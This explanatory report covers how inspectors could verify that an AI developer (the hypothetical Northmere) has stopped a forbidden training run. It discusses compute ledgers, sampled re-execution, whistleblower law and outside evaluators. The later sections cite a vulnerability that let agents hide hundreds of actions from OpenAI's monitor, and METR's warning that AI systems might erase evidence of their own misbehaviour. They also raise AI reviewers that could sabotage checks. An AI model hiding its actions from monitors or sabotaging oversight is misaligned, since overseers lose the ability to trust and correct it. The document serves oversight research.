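For those chips, and for any job that a classifier flags, the inspector has to read the records. Copos and Peisert found that many scheduler logs record only the program's name, which may be uninformative, such as "a.out", a default name for a compiled program. Dean and Larsen's proposed database would be much more informative because it includes the code.

Unlike sensor readings, a job's code shows which weights the job starts from, what data it uses and whether it saves a changed model at the end. A reviewer at Northmere could check the starting weights against the hashes deposited for Heron-3, then look for Heron-3's outputs in the training data. If a job listed as a safety test saved an improved model, the reviewer would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

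Code review needs no new technology, but it requires deep access and a lot of time from skilled reviewers. Copos and Peisert note that automated code analysis usually gives an incomplete picture, and that closely monitoring a program while it runs slows it down. Code review is therefore practical only for selected jobs. It also works only if the code reviewers see is the code that ran.

### Re-running a sample of the work

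An inspector can test that assumption by running part of the job again. If the declared code, data and starting weights are genuine, they should produce the declared result. Shavit built the 2023 monitoring scheme around this check, and later proposals have developed it further. For training, it works as follows:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the model weights in the chip's memory and records a hash of them.
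2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. The inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes and asks for the transcript that explains each one.
4. The inspector re-runs a few short segments of the transcript, from one saved copy of the weights to the next, and compares the results.

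The check is possible because a set of weights is almost unique to the data and settings that produced it, so a developer would find it hard to invent a different, innocent history that ends in the same weights. The comparison has to allow a small difference, because tiny hardware variations make even identical runs give slightly different results. To protect trade secrets, the re-running would take place on a disconnected cluster that both sides trust, and the inspector would receive only hashes outside it.

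Re-running everything would cost as much as the original work, so the method depends on sampling. If 1% of jobs breach the order and an inspector examines 300 at random, the chance of drawing at least one forbidden job is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The result is nearly the same whether the company ran 50,000 jobs or five million. It assumes that inspectors recognise every breach they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching a breach falls to 78%, and they must check about 600 jobs to bring it back to 95%.

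A more serious problem is that the forbidden work may be one very large job. If it is one of 100,000 jobs, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Inspectors should therefore weight the sample by chip-hours, as Dean and Larsen do, or sample chips instead of jobs, as Shavit does.

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect. Suppose Northmere spreads a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP over a 90-day order. At the H100's nominal speed the run needs about 129 of the company's 20,000 chips. If each chip records its weights every ten days on average, about 95% of those 129 chips will hold at least one record from any 30-day period. The share of all chips that hold evidence is then

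*q* = (129 ÷ 20,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.0061,

and for a 90% chance of finding one, inspectors need to examine

ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 376 chips,

or about 125 every 30 days. That is a manageable workload. Using the nominal speed is also cautious, since a run at realistic speed would occupy more chips and be easier to find.

Many chips already in use lack the security features that Shavit's scheme requires. Researchers have found ways to forge the transcripts used in an earlier version of the check, and Shavit leaves a reliable version as an open problem. In 2023 there was no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would have exempted some chips from recording weights. The classifiers tested since then could reduce the number of exempt chips.

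### From one scheme to several layers

Baker and colleagues try to avoid depending on a single mechanism. They separate checking that declared work is what the company claims from checking that no undeclared work is happening. Re-running a sample of the declared work helps with the first. For the second, they would compare the amount of declared computing with an independent estimate of the site's total.

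One proposal has six layers of verification, three of them technical. Security features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but owners might have to replace chips that lack them. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, could be added to existing machines, as could sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

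Baker and colleagues argue that, in principle, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. But they say many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and they expect developers to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more specific design that would need no new AI chips. Network taps record the data going into and out of the servers. The company keeps the records, and the inspector receives only their hashes, which would no longer match if the company altered a record. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the company must bring the matching records into a sealed, disconnected facility,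 where computers re-run the work and release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

This scheme's main addition to Shavit's is detailed coverage of inference. An inspector could check whether the answers that Northmere logged as Heron-2's came from Heron-2. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the share of computing that goes to training, are too coarse to catch secret work. That seems right for a complete stop but too harsh for a slowdown, where totals can still be informative.

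Cankaya also argues that sparse sampling could deter violations, because a company that wants to appear compliant has to escape detection every time, while the inspector needs to catch it only once. The argument is weaker if a mismatch may not prove a violation. A software fault or a stray particle that flips one bit in memory could also cause a mismatch, so a guilty company could blame an error and an innocent one could be falsely accused. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, every million workloads would produce 1,000 false alarms to explain. The draft therefore calls for testing to learn what ordinary errors look like, and for an agreed procedure in which the company discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear.

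The design is still a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to find its mistakes. Cankaya aims to keep its cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, and ideally below 1%. The design also requires continuous physical monitoring of the site.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the distinction

All these methods work best when training and inference are separate activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. If separate chips generate the model's attempts at its tasks, those chips never run a backward pass. A classifier that labels their work as inference is therefore correct, but the inspector can still miss a forbidden training run.

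Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe RL as a large amount of inference with a small amount of conventional training, but they do not measure the proportions. The same RL run can be mostly training when measured in FLOP and mostly inference when measured in GPU-hours. If a model generates each token once and learns from it once, generation takes a forward pass, while learning takes a forward and a backward pass, or three times as much arithmetic. Generation is then only a quarter of the operations. It usually takes up a much larger share of the chip time, because a model writes one token after another and leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Developers may also discard many attempts without training on them, which increases generation's share by either measure.

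There is little evidence on detecting reinforcement learning (RL). Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list ordinary RL among the training jobs they tested, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether traffic limits would stop it. RL also complicates Shavit's scheme, in which one defence against forged transcripts is to make the developer commit to its training data in advance, because in RL the model produces much of that data during the run.

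*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two kinds of work may become harder to separate as their designs converge. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference and classes power monitoring during inference as speculative. Mathematical proofs that a stated computation produced a given output still need research. The paper considers attestation a near-term option. In attestation, secure hardware certifies what ran inside it, but cloud services do not yet offer this to customers in a usable form.

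An inspector can learn more by checking which model is running than by trying to decide whether the work counts as training. Reinforcement learning (RL) repeatedly changes a model's weights, so the chips that generate its attempts at tasks need new copies of the model throughout the run. A server that answers customers can keep the same copy for weeks. If the order permits only Heron-2, with a known hash, frequent reloading is suspicious, and recomputing a sample of the answers with the permitted model should reveal whether the running model has changed.

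That check does not help when the permitted model produces training data for the forbidden one. The model order prohibits Heron-3 from being the source of such data, but Heron-2 could also write problems or grade answers for Heron-3. The chips would be running the permitted model and doing genuine inference, and the breach would be using the output to train Heron-3. Dean and Larsen's database has a field for whether an exchange is later used in training, but the company fills it in, and its own staff are the people most likely to know whether the entry is true.

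## Finding continued research that computing records miss

A company can end a large training run and keep working on the same model. Its researchers can test ideas on a few chips, design a better training method, prepare data, or plan the next run on paper. An inspector who has only a ledger, power readings and a classifier will probably miss all of this, because the evidence is mostly in code, documents, messages and people's memories.

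### Research that needs little computing

Developers usually try a new method on small models before using it in a large run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For about half of those methods, the inventors had used less computing capacity than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. At the speed in the earlier example, eight chips perform that many operations in 3.6 days. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

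A better algorithm reduces the computing that later runs need. Suppose Northmere's staff find a change that cuts the computing Heron-3 needs by 30%. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes 29 days on 10,000 chips, would then take about 20 days. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, Northmere could train a model as good as one that used to need 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Much data preparation, such as collecting and filtering text, can run on ordinary processors. Theoretical work may use no accelerators at all.

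However, Scher reports that many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the benefits of several of the most important improvements vary with scale. To be confident that an idea works at scale, a researcher therefore has to run bigger tests, which are easier to detect. Stopping the large runs presumably slows a project, but by an unknown amount, because nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing holds back AI research overall.

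### Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms

Scher asks how governments could verify a ban on AI research under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The paper does not settle which research to ban. This gap matters because compliance would be far easier to check under some definitions than others.

The number of people involved affects how verifiable a ban is, as does the need for computing. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to the most advanced AI, so inspectors could monitor people as well as chips. An order against one project might involve only a few dozen researchers.

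That advantage shrinks as AI systems do more of the research, because anyone can copy a model and a copy is harder to find than a person. But monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring an employee.

Criminal penalties would also deter many researchers and investors. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The figure is of little use for predicting the effect of a voluntary pause, which carries no criminal penalty.

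The paper sorts its candidate mechanisms by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, intelligence gathering, sting operations |
| Declared organisations likely to do banned research | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors, signed statements from several employees, advance review of research plans |
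| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, screening what people ask models to do, lists of approved models |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Securing algorithms and data, keeping models that can do AI research from spreading |

Five of the 28 mechanisms are not verification in the usual sense. Training researchers in the rules, for example, makes breaches less likely but does not detect them. Scher ranks the mechanisms informally, gives each about a paragraph, and presents the paper as early work, so the paper is best read as a list of mechanisms to test.

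Several could start almost immediately, including whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements. Most of the chip-monitoring mechanisms need substantial research first.

### Whistleblowers, interviews, searches and code review

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods for finding covert projects. The paper recommends anonymous channels and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In international cases, governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

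Baker and colleagues point out that an organisation might block or alter an employee's messages as well as punish the sender. Employees may also know too little to recognise a breach. Someone at Northmere might know that colleagues still meet about Heron-3, but not that the company has declared in its weekly statement that all such work has ended. Inspectors could show employees the relevant declarations during interviews and ask whether they are accurate. Baker and colleagues also propose that both sides agree beforehand on what staff may disclose. Employees would be protected when describing a suspected breach, but could hand over copies of models or code only within a secure system.

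The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for interviews, since it lets inspectors question staff at a facility. Scher suggests that the researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This could easily backfire, because a researcher may not speak freely in front of an official from the government that runs the secret project. Under a domestic order, a company lawyer in the room would cause the same problem.

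Scher also lists polygraphs but acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability for screening. Inspectors would probably learn more by asking several people separately what they worked on in a given week, then comparing the answers with meeting records and code changes.

Research is difficult to do from memory, so people write down ideas and results, and searches under warrant can find those notes even after the chips have moved to other work. Scher proposes having an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve the warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that a country has no right to refuse, but no country has ever requested one. A power that governments find too confrontational to use may not deter much. Under the model order, inspectors can already enter Northmere's sites without notice, so they would need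 a warrant mainly for homes and personal devices.

Scher favours automated methods for declared organisations. An AI system would screen all of a company's code, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents, and report only what bears on compliance. Because this review does not depend on the size of a job, it could catch an experiment on eight chips as readily as one on 8,000. But inspectors would have to confirm that all of the code was reviewed. They would also need an AI reviewer that is good at the task, that the company cannot trick, and that does not sabotage the check.

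Inspectors may also find secret research when a developer tries to use its results. Someone who has developed a better method on a hidden cluster will usually want to run it on a large cluster, which inspectors are more likely to be watching. Scher therefore proposes that developers submit the code for training runs on monitored clusters, so that inspectors can check it for previously unknown methods. This would not catch a run on undeclared compute, but it makes secret research less valuable to anyone who depends on declared chips.

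### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving inspectors most of this access at once. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside both countries' leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to communications, work logs, code and computing telemetry, so they could see about as much as a company's head of security. They could also question staff and examine the hardware. The plan goes further than most plans for embedded evaluators because the inspectors would answer partly to a rival government.

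The article argues that inspection needs no new technology because companies already keep the records, and inspectors need only permission to read them. It cites as precedent the two decades in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand. But small experiments would be harder to count than warheads because they are easy to describe as something else.

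The obvious objection to whole-lab inspection is that it would expose trade secrets. The article argues that these secrets are poorly protected anyway, since employees change jobs and share breakthroughs on internal chat, and a foreign government can bribe staff or break into networks. That may well be true, but a thief gets only part of the information and a company can make theft harder, while inspection would give a rival nearly everything. Inspection could also spread the efficient training methods that make large runs cheaper, leaving both countries better prepared to race if the agreement collapsed. The objection is much weaker for a domestic order, because the inspectors need not come from a competitor.

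AI Frontiers addresses staff privacy only by noting that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help automate work. Employees who accepted that have not agreed to let a foreign government read their messages. Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could misuse such monitoring for political repression. Limiting monitoring to the work accounts of the stopped project's staff would reduce the intrusion, as would automated screening that shows a human only the suspicious items.

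The third objection is that inspectors could never read so many records. The article suggests that inspectors direct the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trust, to search for possible violations. Outside agents seem clearly better, because a company under suspicion should not supply the tool that searches its files. The difficulties Scher raises about AI code review apply to both kinds of agent. The article also proposes examining the jobs that use the most computing first. That makes sense for finding a large run, but it means small experiments are examined last.

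The claim about technology is therefore right about access to records but too strong about searching them. Inspectors could begin reading Northmere's records tomorrow and would probably find careless violations. Whether AI tools can reliably find carefully hidden violations among millions of messages and code changes is still an open technical question.

Readers of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on LessWrong raised a different problem, that security agencies would keep classified projects away from inspectors. One reply compared this with nuclear enrichment, where refusing to admit inspectors is itself a reason for other states to apply pressure. The comparison works for large data centres that outsiders can find, but it is not much help with a small research cluster that nobody knows about.

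### What US law protects at present

Most of these methods depend on staff being willing to talk. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, although laws for particular industries and subjects protect some. The most important law for AI staff is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which prohibits employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company.

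California law would probably protect an employee who reports a breach of a regulator's stop order, because disobeying a lawful order is normally a violation of law. Protection is less certain for an employee who reports a breach of a funder's order, because that breach may violate only a contract.

If a company secretly breaks a voluntary pause, it may not have broken any law, in which case section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who reports it. California's SB 53 extends some protection to reports of danger. But SB 53 covers safety disclosures only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Continued work on a paused model might not meet that standard, and an employee would have to judge the risk before speaking.

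Existing laws offer some ways around the gap. If a company wrote the pause into the safety framework that SB 53 requires, ignoring the pause might break the law. Falsely telling investors that it had paused could violate securities law. Illinois protects employees who report in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that judge-made protections exist in other states, though their scope is hard to predict. Even with these options, an engineer in San Francisco could not easily tell whether the law would protect them if they reported a violation.

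Confidentiality rules add to the risk. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A report about a broken voluntary pause could easily contain trade secrets and fall outside that immunity.

Contracts can also keep people quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million in shares at risk. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. LawAI adds that the company promised to drop the terms from future contracts, but the law that allowed them did not change.

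### The federal bills

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI violation" to a regulator, Congress, or someone with authority inside the company. The term includes breaking federal law and failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with double back pay. Nondisclosure and arbitration agreements could not remove these rights.

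The bill does not mention voluntary pauses, so an employee reporting that work had secretly continued would need a reasonable belief that this was a failure to deal with a serious danger. It would look like such a failure if the company had said it paused because a model was escaping its controls, but the employee would have a weaker case if the company had given no reason or cited costs. The bill also offers no financial reward, unlike the SEC programme that Scher recommends as a model, and it does not cover disclosures to the press.

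Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending on 5 November. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill at the end of November.

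The House had a separate draft, the Great American AI Act, with its own whistleblower terms. Its sponsors split it into several bills, none of which had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities. State protections may not come quickly either. A Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died this year after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

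In the meantime, a stop order can itself protect staff who report violations. The model order lets inspectors interview Northmere's staff in private, but it should also prohibit retaliation, release staff from any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a report to the Authority, and name an office to receive reports. A company that pauses voluntarily can promise its staff the same protections in writing. If it refuses, outsiders have reason to trust the pause less.

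### A project that continues at small scale

Suppose Northmere ends the Heron-3 run on time on 3 March and reassigns the chips to serve Heron-2's customers, but the project's staff keep working. Some test a new training method on small models, using eight chips that they log as permitted research. Others have Heron-2 write practice problems for Heron-3, or plan the next stage of training in meetings. Another rents a small server from a cloud company and claims the cost as an expense.

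The eight chips use 2,688 GPU-hours a fortnight, or 0.04% of Northmere's total. The unexplained time in the earlier ledger was 150 times larger. Over 90 days, the eight chips could complete about 25 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each. Together, these experiments would use a quarter of the model order's 10²³ FLOP limit on other training.

The model order does not clearly forbid all of this. Its first clause does not cover a small model trained from scratch to test a method. The Authority would need to add a clause forbidding Northmere from doing any work, at any scale, to prepare for continuing Heron-3. Inspectors could check compliance with the new clause using staff records, which often show what a piece of work was for.

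| Continued work | What computing records show | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a training method on small models | A few chips on permitted research | Code changes, experiment notes, charts comparing results with Heron-3's |
| Writing training data with Heron-2 | Ordinary inference | The requests sent to Heron-2, the folders where the answers go, data-processing code |
| Planning the next stage | Nothing | Calendars, meeting notes, messages, interviews |
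| Experiments on a rented server | Nothing on Northmere's own machines | Expense claims, network logs, the cloud company's bills |

The inspector should start with the people who worked on Heron-3 in February. Northmere can supply a list of them and their new assignments, which the inspector can compare with what each person did after 3 March. If an engineer who has supposedly moved to customer support changes Heron-3's training code every day, that needs an explanation. The inspector can then interview members of the team separately and show them the company's latest signed statement.

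Some traces will have innocent explanations. Staff may discuss Heron-3 because they are archiving its files or answering the inspector's own questions, so one message about it is weak evidence. A month of experiments measured against Heron-3's last results would be much stronger evidence, especially if those experiments were missing from the weekly statements.

If the inspector finds nothing, they have another chance to detect continued research when Northmere applies to resume. The model order requires the company to preserve its code, so the inspector can compare the version from 3 March with the one Northmere wants to use for the new run. Northmere would have to show where any new method came from. The source might be a published paper or a permitted project, and either should have dated records. If the staff worked out the method in conversation and wrote nothing down until the order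 ended, the inspector could see that the code had changed but not when they had the idea.

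## Making the monitor independent of the organisation it watches

The model order lets Northmere apply to resume once an independent assessor has confirmed that the company has corrected its faults. But the order does not specify who chooses the assessor, who pays, or which records the assessor may see. Northmere could hire a consultant who hopes for more of its business, provide only a summary written by its own staff, and still satisfy the clause. Chip ledgers, power readings and staff interviews have the same weakness if the company controls the person who checks them.

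### Five possible monitors

| Monitor | Access | Expertise | Main conflict of interest | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Nearly everything, at once | Knows the company's systems best | Company leaders decide its pay and promotions | Can warn executives or the board |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Varies, but can hire specialists | Wants to keep the client | Can refuse to approve a statement |
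| Cloud or data-centre operator | Chips, power, traffic and bills, but rarely code | Strong on machines, weaker on research | Earns money from the customer's computing | Can switch off the machines |
| Regulator | Whatever the law allows | Often short of specialists | Political pressure | Can issue orders and penalties |
| International body | Whatever a treaty allows | Depends on experts from member states | Rivalry between member states | Can report a breach to governments |

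Northmere's own security staff would probably notice continued work on Heron-3 before anyone else. They are also the easiest monitor to overrule, because they work for the executives who want the research to continue.

An outside auditor has no career to protect inside the company but may want the next contract. The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

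A cloud operator can cut off a customer's access to chips faster than a regulator could get a court order. However, the operator loses income when the customer stops computing, and it may not know which of the customer's jobs are forbidden. If the developer owns its data centres, it is also the operator.

Governments have some of the expertise a regulator would need. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's staff at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. But CAISI had access only through a voluntary agreement. IFP, a US think tank, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million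 a year.

A government can have a conflict of interest too. IFP wants the United States both to manage the risks of automated AI research and to extend its lead over foreign competitors. It argues that the lead would give the country more time to manage the risks. But an agency responsible for both goals could be tempted to overlook a breach by a leading American company.

An international body could reassure rival countries that the others were complying. It would need their consent for access and, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to leave enforcement to governments. IFP more modestly suggests that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity.

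For a domestic stop order, the regulator seems the best of the five to put in charge, because it can both compel access and order a halt. It could draw on others' work by appointing outside specialists, questioning the internal team and comparing the company's logs with the cloud operator's bills.

### What makes a monitor independent

A monitor that the company can dismiss has a reason to be lenient, so its independence depends first on who appoints and pays it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

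A monitor that refuses fees can still depend on the company it watches. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested models for several AI companies. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it acknowledged that companies had provided computing credits and non-public access. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can presumably afford to pay for its own computing. But it has no substitute for access to the companies' internal systems, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite it back. A regulator could remove that pressure by appointing the monitor and recovering the cost through a compulsory charge on the company.

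The monitor also needs raw data rather than summaries. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence about the risk from automated research. METR (2026) found that the company's summary had counted one missing answer as negative. The mistake was small, and METR had larger doubts about the survey's sample size and framing, but a reader with only the summary could not have found the mistake. A summary in a stop order's ledger could hide much more, because a single line such as "permitted safety tests" might cover thousands of jobs.

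Even raw data is unreliable if someone can change it before the monitor sees it. For a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Of these, the documents are the hardest to tailor because staff wrote them for another purpose, but the company could still choose which ones to share. For computing records, the better protection is to send the monitor a copy of each entry, or at least a hash, as soon as the machine creates it.

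A company's AI systems, as well as its managers, might alter the records, so an honest company could give an inspector a false log without knowing it. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record their actions as security-critical infrastructure.

The monitor's right to publish matters most when a pause is voluntary, because nobody has the power to act on a private report and publication is the only way for the findings to put pressure on the company. When a regulator has ordered the stop, the monitor mainly needs to be able to send the regulator its full findings without the company's approval.

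Finally, the monitor must be able to return and check repairs. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took into account the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make to the February report. With those changes, METR had no remaining objection to how the company presented the evidence. METR (2026) also promised a further review if the corrected public version differed in ways that affected its opinion. This is a good procedure, but a repaired computer system is much harder to check than a corrected document, because the monitor has to repeat the test that originally failed.

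### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the terms. Each organisation sent one researcher. The two could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

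The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Under a stop order, an inspector who relied on that system to list the jobs agents had started could miss a forbidden one.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had resumed its most advanced training three weeks earlier. The fixes may well have worked, but the only evidence the public had was OpenAI's own statement.

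The publication terms were weak too. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from that summary and, according to The Straits Times, the evaluators could not independently disclose what the company had redacted, although they expected more transparency in future reviews. They also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

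The pilot nonetheless gives a good reason to let outsiders read code, since two people found flaws in three weeks that the company had apparently missed. Earlier, three outside researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face had far more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident. Inspectors who plan to search a company's records with AI should expect similar problems for now.

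### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn had better disclosure terms. Its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI help explained much of the speedup, WPXI reported.

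METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

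This improves on the OpenAI pilot because readers know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters. They still cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, which sounds broader than the "narrowly defined redactions" CNA had described three weeks earlier.

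A public report on a stop order would have the same difficulty. Anthropic considers computing and training information too commercially sensitive to publish, and a compute ledger consists largely of such information. The public might therefore see only the monitor's conclusion, which would be acceptable if a regulator had the full ledger. With a voluntary pause, outsiders would have to trust the monitor.

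### Embedded evaluators so far

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to its employees', and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October Anthropic had begun providing this access. CNA reports that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier by reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

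OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

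| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Broad summary only, with redactions they could not disclose |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to the company's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Company can redact, and METR can question the redactions publicly |
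| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and records, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Company can request redactions, and special rules apply to what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | No results about models used only inside the company |

Some of these limits would defeat the monitoring of a stop order. The forbidden model will usually be unreleased, so Transluce's publication rule would cover the results that mattered. Even with METR's access at Anthropic, an inspector would lack customer data, and so could not easily tell whether someone had logged a training run as customer traffic. The inspector would also lack the model's architecture, which would make it harder to show that a new model continued the forbidden one.

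Apollo's terms for staff interviews would also cause problems. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI when an employee is mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm a true account. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the arrangement.

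Other terms are stronger. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members can at least question the executives.

The plan for METR comes closest to what an inspector would need. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's intention to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run, with access to saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records. An inspector checking whether a particular run had ended would want much the same material. But Mother Jones reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed.

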